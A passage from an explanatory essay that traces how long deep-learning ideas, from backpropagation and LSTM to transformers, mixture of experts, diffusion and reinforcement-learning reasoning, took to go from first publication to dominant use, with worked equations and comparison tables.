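| AlexNet, average of seven networks (the winning entry) | 15.3% |
| Runner-up | 26.2% |

Two of the seven networks in the winning entry had first trained on extra data, the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, which used hand-designed image features. Even a single AlexNet would have beaten it by eight percentage points, whereas the winning programs had barely improved over the previous two years.

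Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence that October. According to Metz, LeCun stood up afterward and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". That same year, a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and others because it used neural networks, and the reviewers thought nothing could be learned from these about how to design a vision system. Within months of Krizhevsky's presentation, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and the two students had set up.

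When the AlexNet paper was republished in 2017, the AlexNet team recalled that computer vision researchers had switched to deep networks "over the next year or two". That puts dominant use at about 2014, which is 34 years after Fukushima's 1980 paper on convolutional networks and two years after the turning point, AlexNet in 2012. The team may remember the switch as somewhat faster than it was. *Citations Are Late* finds deep convolutional networks in 79% of vision papers by 2019, which is compatible with a slower change across the field as a whole. Both lags could reasonably be a year or two longer.

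### The vanishing gradient and the memory cell

LSTM was designed for sequences. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds some of its results from each step into the next, so earlier inputs can affect later outputs. Training it with backpropagation means treating each time step as another layer, so a sequence of 100 words becomes a network 100 layers deep, with the same weights in every layer.

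As the error signal travels back through time, it is multiplied at every step by a weight and by the slope of the squashing function. If that product is 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the signal is left after 100 steps, a problem called the vanishing gradient. If it is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. Sepp Hochreiter analyzed both problems in a 1991 thesis.

With the S-shaped function from the 1986 paper, the error signal usually vanishes. The function's slope is at most 0.25, so the signal shrinks whenever the weight is below 4. Larger weights don't reliably help, because they push the units toward the flat ends of the curve, where the slope drops faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it amplifies the influence of recent steps as much as that of distant ones.

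Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, solved the problem with a unit that multiplies the signal by exactly 1. This memory cell holds a number, s, and carries it over unchanged from one step to the next. On its own, such a cell would be hard to use. The same incoming weight would have to let in the inputs worth storing and keep out all the others, and the outgoing weight would face a similar conflict. So they added two gates, small units whose values lie between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The network learns when to open them. At time t the cell follows

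s(t) = s(t − 1) + i(t) × g(t)

y(t) = o(t) × h(s(t))

Here g(t) is the new information, and the input gate, i(t), determines how much of it the cell stores. The function h squashes the stored number, and the output gate, o(t), determines how much of the result the rest of the network receives as the cell's output, y(t).

Suppose the input gate opens fully at step 1, when g is 0.8, and then stays shut for 999 steps. The equation becomes s(t) = s(t − 1), so the cell still holds 0.8 at step 1,000. The error signal travels back along the same route and reaches step 1 at full strength, because s(t − 1) enters the equation with a factor of 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber ensured this by cutting off any part of the signal that left the cell and would have traveled further back by other routes.

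The 1997 paper tested LSTM only on artificial problems. One required the network to remember the first symbol of a sequence until the end. One standard method for recurrent networks succeeded in up to 78% of trials when the gap was four steps, but never when it was ten. LSTM succeeded every time with a gap of 100 steps, after about 5,000 training sequences. In the hardest version, it handled gaps of 1,000 steps filled with distracting symbols.

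These results were convincing about memory, but they gave engineers little reason to switch. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber themselves wrote that existing recurrent networks had no clear practical advantage over ordinary networks that looked at a short window of the input. They had also found several benchmark problems so easy that trying random weights solved them faster.

### From handwriting contests to Google Translate

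The version of LSTM that later became popular added a forget gate, which the older Wikipedia article *Long short-term memory* lists as part of the common design. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins introduced this gate around 2000. It multiplies s(t − 1) by a number between 0 and 1, so the cell can clear its memory. Without it, the stored number can keep growing when the input is one continuous stream.

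LSTM's first big wins came in 2009, 12 years after the original paper, when a system by Alex Graves won three contests for reading connected handwriting, in French, Arabic and Farsi. In 2013, Graves, Mohamed and Hinton used LSTM to set a record on a standard test of recognizing speech sounds, with an error rate of 17.7%, and by 2015 Google was using it in voice search.

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) was the turning point in translation. It used one LSTM network to convert an English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second that generated a French sentence from that list. The system scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, compared with 33.3 for a conventional system that pieced translations together from a large table of phrases. The lead was small, but the new approach was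 competing with one that had been refined for years.

Google switched within two years. In September 2016, its researchers described a translation system with eight LSTM layers for reading and eight for writing. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* reported that it made 60% fewer errors on average than the phrase-based system Google Translate was using, based on human raters' side-by-side comparisons of isolated, simple sentences. The improvement on long or difficult text may have been smaller. Google began using the new system for Chinese to English that month and extended it to other languages over the following months.

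With 2016 as the start of dominant use in translation, LSTM has a full lag of 19 years (21 if counted from a 1995 technical report) and a turning-point lag of two. The 2014 paper is the turning point because it set off a rush into the field, which the handwriting contests did not do. Using the contests instead would make the turning-point lag seven years.

LSTM took 19 years to become the leading design for machine translation and held that position for perhaps two or three years. In June 2017, less than nine months after Google's paper, another team at Google published the transformer, which does not use recurrence. It translated better after less training, and within about two years it was the standard design for new translation systems.

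### How much the three cases have in common

| Idea and task | First publication | Turning point | Dominant use | Full lag | Turning-point lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, image recognition | 1970 | 1986 | 2012 | 42 | 26 |
| Convolutional networks, image recognition | 1980 | 2012 | 2014 | 34 | 2 |
| LSTM, machine translation | 1997 | 2014 | 2016 | 19 | 2 |

The first two rows both end with AlexNet's win in 2012, because AlexNet was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, and they overlap for more than 30 years. (Ending backpropagation's lags at the field's switch in 2014 instead of at the contest would add two years to each.) LSTM's lag overlaps with both from 1997 to 2012, when neural networks in general were out of favor. A forecaster who treats the three lags as separate observations therefore counts much of the same wait three times.

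The two-year lags from the turning points measure how fast a field changes its methods once a result has persuaded it. They exclude the time an idea waits for such a result, which can be long even when it has promising early results and paying customers. Convolutional networks had an earlier success with the zip-code reader, and if that were the turning point, their lag would be 25 years, close to backpropagation's 26.

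## Two short lags: deep Q-learning to AlphaGo, transformers to GPT-3

The usual examples of a short lag are two recent cases. In December 2013 the London company DeepMind published a program that learned to play Atari games, and in March 2016 its Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and less than three years later OpenAI announced GPT-3, a transformer trained with about 14,000 times as much computation as the original. The first case is much weaker evidence because AlphaGo was not a larger version of the Atari program, whereas GPT-3 was a larger version of the transformer.

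### Learning from delayed rewards

The Atari program combined a deep network with Q-learning, a method from Christopher Watkins's 1989 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. Watkins wanted to know how an animal could learn good behavior from experience alone. He recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that the work began at a 1987 workshop, where he interrupted a talk to ask about animal learning and the speaker replied that it had "all been done". Richard Sutton, who was in the audience, liked the question and gave Watkins a paper on a program that learned to balance a pole. Watkins found the theory behind it in a 1962 book. The book's methods needed a complete description of the learner's world, and Watkins worked out how to learn good behavior without one.

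Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward for taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible after that. It corrects the estimate after every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the new situation, and max is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction.

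Suppose the estimate for moving left is 5. The player moves left, scores 1 point, and reaches a situation where the best action has an estimate of 8. With γ at 0.9, the move now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, which is 3.2 more than the old estimate. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.32, to 5.32. The update uses only the point scored and the estimates, so nobody has to label moving left as correct. Over many repetitions, these updates spread credit for a reward back to the moves that made it possible.

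When there are few situations, a program can keep its estimates in a table. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that these estimates converge on the true values if the program tries every action often enough.

A video game has too many possible screens to list in a table, so a program needs a way to generalize from one screen to similar ones, which a neural network can provide. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which used a small network and a relative of Q-learning, outplayed the best human backgammon players in the early 1990s. Like LeCun's check reader, it persuaded few people outside its niche. Attempts to repeat its success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers decided that the method suited only backgammon, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Theorists also showed that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, with its estimates never settling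 down. Most of the field moved to simpler methods that it could prove would converge.

### What the Atari network added

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went back to neural networks. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, was a convolutional network that took in the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels, and output an estimated value for each joystick action. After the early part of training, the program chose a random action a tenth of the time and otherwise the one with the highest estimated value. The network's error was the difference in square brackets in Watkins's rule, and backpropagation adjusted the weights to reduce it.

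Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that learns from them in order adjusts too much to whatever is happening at the moment. Its own choices make this worse, because a program that currently favors moving left will mostly see the left side of the screen. DeepMind addressed this with experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin had described 20 years earlier. The program stored its most recent million frames and trained on random batches of 32 drawn from them.

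The network also had to learn from a target that it computed itself. Raising the estimate for one screen tends to raise the estimates for similar screens, including the next one, so the target moves whenever the network changes. A second version, published in *Nature* in February 2015, therefore computed max Q(s′, a′) with a separate target network, a copy of the main network that was refreshed only once every 10,000 updates.

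The team tested both additions on Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The full program scored about 317. Without the target network it scored 241, and without replay it scored 10. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* also reports that performance dropped severely without replay.

The 2013 version played seven games. The human scores are those of an expert after about two hours with each game.

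| Game | Best earlier reinforcement learning program | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human expert on three of the seven games and was far behind on three others, which require planning further ahead. (The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it with human-level play on six games, which these scores do not support.) DQN beat the earlier reinforcement learning programs on all seven, but Mnih and colleagues claim the record on only six because a program that evolved its strategies instead of learning them had a higher best score on Space Invaders.

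The 2015 version played 49 games, outperforming earlier reinforcement learning programs on 43 and reaching at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each. According to *Learning to Play*, a network trained on one game could not play another well.

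### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo played its first formal match on October 5–9, 2015, and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Fan Hui won two of the five faster, informal games they also played, according to course notes from the University of Alberta. DeepMind kept the match secret until January 2016, when *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the program. That March, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

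A Go player has around 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts around 150 turns, so no computer can examine every continuation. AlphaGo used two convolutional networks to decide which continuations to examine. One, the policy network, gave a probability for each legal move. It first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in online games, and was right 57% of the time. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself and was trained with policy gradients, which made the winner's moves more likely after each game and the loser's less likely. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

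The value network estimated who would win from a given position. It was first trained on the human games, but it memorized them because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its error was twice as large on new positions as on training positions. Silver and colleagues then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. Training on these positions made the two errors almost equal.

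AlphaGo combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations by trying them out many thousands of times. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of trying the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is how often the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 0.4 starts with a bonus proportional to 0.4, which falls to 0.1 after three tries. The search therefore starts with moves a strong player might make and returns to them only if the results are good. When it reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game from there to the end. After the search, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

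### Whether AlphaGo belongs to deep Q-learning

The Q in AlphaGo's search has little to do with Q-learning. It is an average of results collected while choosing the current move, whereas Watkins's Q is a lasting estimate that the program corrects by comparing it with its own next estimate. AlphaGo had no such update, no replay memory and no target network. Silver and colleagues mention the Atari program in their introduction only as an example of what convolutional networks could do, alongside image classification and face recognition.

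Three of the seven people who wrote the 2013 Atari paper (David Silver, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Ioannis Antonoglou) also worked on AlphaGo. Both programs paired convolutional networks with reinforcement learning. AlphaGo's value network was trained on one position from each game, which solved much the same problem that replay had solved for Atari. But reinforcement learning had a smaller role in AlphaGo than one might expect. In the search, the policy network trained only to imitate people worked better than the one that had improved by self-play, probably because people consider a wider range of good moves. AlphaGo benefited from self-play mainly through the value network.

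The lag to AlphaGo depends on which of its possible ancestors one counts from.

| Starting point | Years to the Lee Sedol match in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, 1989 | 27 |
| Policy gradients, 1992 | 24 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 | 10 |
| DQN, 2013 | 3 |

AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui came 22 months after DQN, and its match with Lee Sedol came 27 months after, a difference of two to three calendar years. But AlphaGo seems to belong to a different line of work and not to have grown out of deep Q-learning, in which case these intervals don't measure a lag between an idea and its use at scale. They do show how quickly a well-funded team could move from one success to a harder, related problem.

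The Atari work is a fairer end point for Q-learning. By about 2015, deep Q-learning was the standard starting point for research on Atari games. That makes the full lag 26 years, counted from Watkins's thesis, and the turning-point lag two years, counted from the 2013 paper. LSTM's lags are similar, at 19 years and two years.

### Dominance in games

AlphaGo's successors relied on reinforcement learning much more heavily. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It used no human games and had a single network, which produced both move probabilities, p, and an estimate of the result, v. In each position of a self-play game, the search used the network to work out better move probabilities, π. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

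(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. (The full formula also penalizes large weights.) The first part pulls v toward the result, and the second pulls p toward the search's choices. Since the search plays better than the network alone, imitating it improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

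Two months later DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero. Byrnes takes this program as a model for the next paradigm. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

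Deep reinforcement learning had become the leading approach for games like these, but not for AI in general. A game has exact rules and a clear score, and a computer can easily play it millions of times, but few practical tasks are like that. In the 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the writer Gwern Branwen still described deep reinforcement learning agents as "the most infuriatingly fiddly area" of deep learning. Even in LLMs, reinforcement learning is only one stage of training.

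### Attention

The transformer came out of machine translation. The 2014 LSTM translator had to encode every sentence, however long, as a fixed-length list of numbers. In September 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio avoided this with a network that could draw on every word of the original while producing each word of the translation. The network learned how much weight to give each original word, a method they called attention. Google's 2016 translation system combined attention with LSTM.

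In June 2017, Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced the transformer, which kept attention and dropped the recurrent network.

For every word, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers. The query represents what information would help to interpret the word, the key represents what the word has to offer to others, and the value is the information it passes on. The layer then computes

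Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q here is a table of the queries, with one row per word, and is unrelated to Q-learning. K and V hold the keys and values in the same way. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ gives a score for every pair of words, which is high when the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, stops long keys from producing extreme scores. The softmax function turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

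In a simplified example, the word "it" in "The cat slept because it was tired" attends only to "cat", "slept" and itself. Each key has four numbers, so √d is 2. If the query for "it" gives scores of 6, 2 and 0 with the three keys, dividing by 2 leaves 3, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to each of these, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, then divides by their total of 23.8 to get weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The new representation of "it" is therefore mostly the value of "cat", and later layers can treat the pronoun as referring to the animal.

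This calculation for "it" doesn't depend on the result for "because". A computer can therefore work out the queries, keys and values for all the words at once, and then all the scores, as a few large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very well. An LSTM can't do this, because its memory cell at step t depends on the cell at step t − 1. It needs 1,000 steps to read 1,000 words, however many chips are available. A transformer needs only as many steps as it has layers, and the original had six layers for reading and six for writing.

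The same is true when a transformer learns to predict text. It has the whole passage during training, so it can make predictions for every position at once, as long as each position can attend only to earlier words. A chatbot still writes one word at a time, because each word depends on those before it. The drawback is that the number of scores grows with the square of the passage's length, so a 1,000-word passage needs a million scores in each attention calculation.

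### From a translator to ChatGPT

OpenAI built its GPT series from the half of the transformer that writes text and trained each model to predict the next token. The models grew much larger from one to the next, with few changes to the design.

| Step | Date | Adjustable values | Years since attention | Years since the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | September 2014 | n/a | 0 | n/a |
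| Transformer (larger version) | June 2017 | 213 million | 2.8 | 0 |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Not published | 8.2 | 5.5 |

Training compute grew even more. The larger version of the 2017 transformer trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. *Attention Is All You Need* assumes that each chip performed 9.5 trillion operations a second, which gives a total of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3's training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, according to Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis*. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 14,000 times the 2017 figure.

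Most of this increase was possible without better hardware. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also gives OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about half of GPT-3's total. AlphaGo Zero came out in 2017, the same year as the transformer, so DeepMind was already using some 7,000 times as much computation on a Go program as Google used on its best translator. Judging only by the number of operations, a company could have trained a transformer nearly as large as GPT-3 within a year or so of the 2017 paper. But companies did not yet have a reason to think the result would justify the cost. GPT-1 and GPT-2 provided that reason step by step.

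GPT-3 is also an example of a lag that ended with a demonstration rather than dominant use. It could translate, do arithmetic or unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. But according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, many researchers at first scoffed at building a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. In 2020 Branwen thought it unlikely that many organizations would change course, let alone start an arms race, but by mid-2022 several had built their own versions of GPT-3. Branwen still expected the largest companies to keep such models from the public for fear of embarrassment, and later called this the essay's most important wrong prediction. Nobody, including OpenAI, foresaw the effect ChatGPT would have.

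The transformer therefore has at least three defensible lags. It was the standard design in machine translation by about 2019, two years after publication. GPT-3 came three years after publication and was a turning point for LLMs, but it was not yet the default for any task. ChatGPT came a little over five years after publication, and its release is the best of these dates for LLMs as general-purpose assistants. Counting from attention in 2014, which is closer to how the 42-year lag for backpropagation is measured, adds almost three years to each. All of these lags are still much shorter than those for convolutional networks and LSTM.

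### How big a step the transformer was

If the transformer was a sudden jump, a successor might overtake LLMs quickly once someone trains it at full size. Forecasters should have more warning if the transformer was one gradual improvement among many.

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared LSTMs with transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage about as well as the transformers did, but they stopped improving after about 100 tokens of context, while the transformers kept improving through all 1,024. The gap widened as the models grew.

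In a 2021 debate about how suddenly AI might progress, Branwen took this as evidence of a jump, pointing out that almost nobody had trained an LSTM with more than about 100 million parameters because LSTMs improved so little when made larger. Branwen argued that without the transformer, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3 and given up after poor results, and progress in the field would have levelled off.

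The reply to Branwen was that the transformer's advantage had been modest at the scale in use at the time. LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017, so the actual change was smaller than a comparison with plain LSTMs suggests. We also can't observe what would have happened without transformers, because researchers would have tried other things. A real jump would require a field already spending far more than its old methods could usefully absorb, and then a new method more than ten times as efficient. Language modeling in 2017 was too small for that. It grew rapidly afterward from a tiny base, which will probably not be true of AI close to human level.

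The 2017 paper's figures support the reply. On English to French, the larger transformer scored 41.8 on BLEU, compared with 39.9 for Google's LSTM system with attention, and took about a sixth of the training compute. A sixfold reduction in compute is valuable, but language models have had several improvements of that order. The FLOP count does understate the transformer's advantage, because a transformer trains in parallel and can finish the same number of operations much sooner.

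Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the advantage changes with scale. They trained transformers and plain LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million adjustable values, on the same web text. For each design they fitted a curve to the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after subtracting the part that no model could remove. With C for training compute, the remaining loss was proportional to

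C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM

The small difference between these exponents compounds as compute grows. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The transformer's advantage, the ratio of the two, therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

| Scale | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer | Basis |
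|---|---|---|
| Smaller models in the experiment | 7.9 times | Measured |
| Larger models in the experiment | 29 times | Measured |
| Typical large training run of 2017 | About 77 times | Extrapolated |
| Typical large training run of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 352 times | Extrapolated, with an older way of scaling up transformers |

GPT-3 used 24 times as much compute as the last row, so the advantage at its scale would be larger still if the curves continue that far. By contrast, improvements to the transformer after 2017, such as new activation functions, helped small and large models about equally. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains through 2023 that they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

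The extrapolated figures are very uncertain because they extend results from small models over several orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, their estimate of 3,360 for the total efficiency gain from all sources became a range of 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might do less badly.

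Branwen was probably right that LSTMs could not have produced GPT-3 at a reasonable cost, and the reply was right that users in 2017 saw a much smaller gain. Even Branwen has not always thought that design matters so much. *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that very large networks might not need complicated attention mechanisms, and *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* again suggested in 2022 that differences between designs disappear at scale. But according to a later note in the second essay, networks without attention have remained "distinctly inferior".

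An advantage that grows with scale is also hard to recognize early. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm might even do worse than its rivals in a small experiment and better in a large one. The transformer avoided this problem because it was already better at translation, and faster to train, at the sizes people could afford in 2017. A successor without such an early win would have to wait until somebody paid for a large test without good results from small ones, which could add years to its lag.

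## Ideas the usual list leaves out

Forecasters use backpropagation, convolutional networks, LSTM, deep Q-learning and the transformer as their standard cases because all five succeeded. Ideas that never came into wide use have no lag to measure, so the comparison leaves them out. Because of this selection on success, the five lags show how long successful ideas took to reach scale, but not how likely an idea is to succeed.

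For an idea that somebody has just published, the chance of dominant use within t years is

P(t) = w × F(t)

where w is the chance that the idea ever becomes dominant, and F(t) is the share of eventual winners that get there within t years. Suppose half of all winners take seven years or less. If one idea in two wins, a new idea has a 25% chance of dominance within seven years. If one in a hundred wins, the chance is 0.5%. The standard cases fit both possibilities equally well.

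A forecaster who asks only how long a successor to LLMs would take can ignore w, because a successor wins by definition. But w matters when someone applies a winner's lag to a particular candidate, such as LeCun's world models, or estimates how long companies would need to find the right candidate. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that if LLMs stop improving, the big companies will spend a few months trying proposals they "already have lying around" until one works. That may be right, but the transformer's lag is no evidence for it, because the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT leave out the time researchers spent on designs that led nowhere.

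### Four more winners

A mixture of experts splits part of a network into many smaller networks, the experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. A gating network scores every expert, keeps the highest few scores, and turns them into weights with the softmax function. The output is

y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)ᵢ is its weight. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the network keeps two, the weights are 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0, and the computer never has to run the last two experts. A model can therefore have far more adjustable values than it uses on any one word.

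Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) introduced the mixture of experts in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, dividing a vowel-recognition task among several very simple networks. For about two decades, the mixture was usually the whole model. That changed in January 2017, when Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made it a layer and put it between two LSTM layers. The gating network, which chooses the experts for each input, tended to choose the same few, which then trained faster and were chosen even more often, so the team added a penalty for uneven use. A model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than ordinary models that used about the same computation per word.

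Most developers stayed with ordinary networks for years, including for GPT-3. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion adjustable values but uses only 37 billion at a time. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* describes a significant rise in the popularity of such models in 2025. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 of the strongest open-weight models (models that anyone can download) as of September 2026, and ten of them use only a fraction of their values for each token.

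If mixture of experts became dominant among large open models in 2025, its full lag is 34 years and its turning-point lag is eight. The eight-year figure is doubtful because the 2017 paper did not prompt a general rush to adopt the idea. If we count instead from Mixtral, a popular open model that the French company Mistral released in December 2023, the turning-point lag is two years. Companies with closed models rarely publish their designs, and some may have switched earlier.

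Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a photograph, and the network learns to estimate the noise. In the version most people built on, a pixel with the value x becomes

√a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

where ε is the noise, and a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the image gets noisier. If x is 0.8, a is 0.25 and ε is −0.4, the pixel becomes 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.87 × 0.4, or about 0.05. The network receives the whole noisy image and has to estimate the −0.4. From a correct estimate, simple algebra recovers the 0.8. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, often over hundreds of steps.

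*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) took the idea of diffusion models from statistical physics. It attracted little attention until 2020, when Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training and produced images about as good as those of the leading method. In 2022, the image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion made diffusion the default for creating pictures from text. The full lag is seven years, and the lag from the 2020 turning point is two.

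Learning from human preferences replaces a score that nobody knows how to write down. People compare two outputs, A and B, and a reward model learns to give each output a score r such that

chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the model gives option A a score of 3 and option B a score of 1, it predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the main system to earn high scores. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, using about 900 comparisons of short video clips.

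The turning point for LLMs was OpenAI's InstructGPT in early 2022. Human raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT followed that November, and by the end of 2023 Anthropic, Google and Meta had all trained chatbots in a similar way. The full lag is therefore six years, and the lag from the turning point is one. Simpler versions without deep networks go back to about 2011, and counting from those would double the full lag to 12 years.

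The newest idea to succeed is reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning. In 2022, researchers at Google found that LLMs solved more arithmetic problems when the examples in their input included the working. The same year, a method called STaR trained a model on its own written-out solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. The turning point came in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1 applied reinforcement learning to long chains of reasoning, but OpenAI published few details. DeepSeek explained its method in January 2025 with R1, which Raschka notes was built on DeepSeek-V3.

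For each problem, DeepSeek's model writes a group of solutions, and a program checks the final answers. If four of 16 solutions are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. In a version trained without human examples of reasoning, accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Other developers adopted similar training during 2025. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), for example, describes a family of models that were all taught to reason with reinforcement learning. The lags are three years and one year.

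Readers who start from a list of landmarks can easily miss the early papers. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives 2022 for learning from human preferences and 2024 for step-by-step reasoning, the years ChatGPT and o1 came out. A reader who mistook these for the dates of first publication would conclude that both ideas succeeded immediately.

### Winners that lost their place and ideas that never won

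Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, were the leading image generators before diffusion. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. If a kind of image is three times as common among the photographs as in the generator's output, the best possible estimate for that kind is 0.75. The generator is trained to make the discriminator wrong, which pushes it to produce more images of that kind. Training ideally ends when the generator's images are so similar to the photographs that the best estimate is always 0.5.

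GAN training was unstable, and a generator could get stuck producing the same few convincing images. A more reliable design based on convolutional networks appeared in late 2015, and by about 2017 GANs were the usual choice for generating realistic images, three years after the original paper and two after the convolutional design. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI reported that diffusion models beat GANs on image quality, and a year later most new image generators used diffusion. GANs had led for about five years, somewhat longer than LSTM did in machine translation.

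Capsule networks were never the best method for any important task. Geoffrey Hinton and two students proposed the idea in 2011 to fix a weakness of convolutional networks, which blur the exact position of each feature and can classify an image as a face even when the mouth is in the wrong place. A capsule is a small group of units whose outputs represent whether a part is present and how it is positioned. The capsules for an eye and a mouth each predict where the face should be, and the network detects a face if the predictions agree.

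In 2017, Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton got capsule networks to work well on handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.25%. But on small color photographs, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, while good convolutional networks were already below 4%. The calculation that checks for agreement between capsules was also slow. Researchers published many variants, but capsules never became a standard method. They can't have failed for lack of attention, because Hinton was by then one of the most famous researchers in the field.

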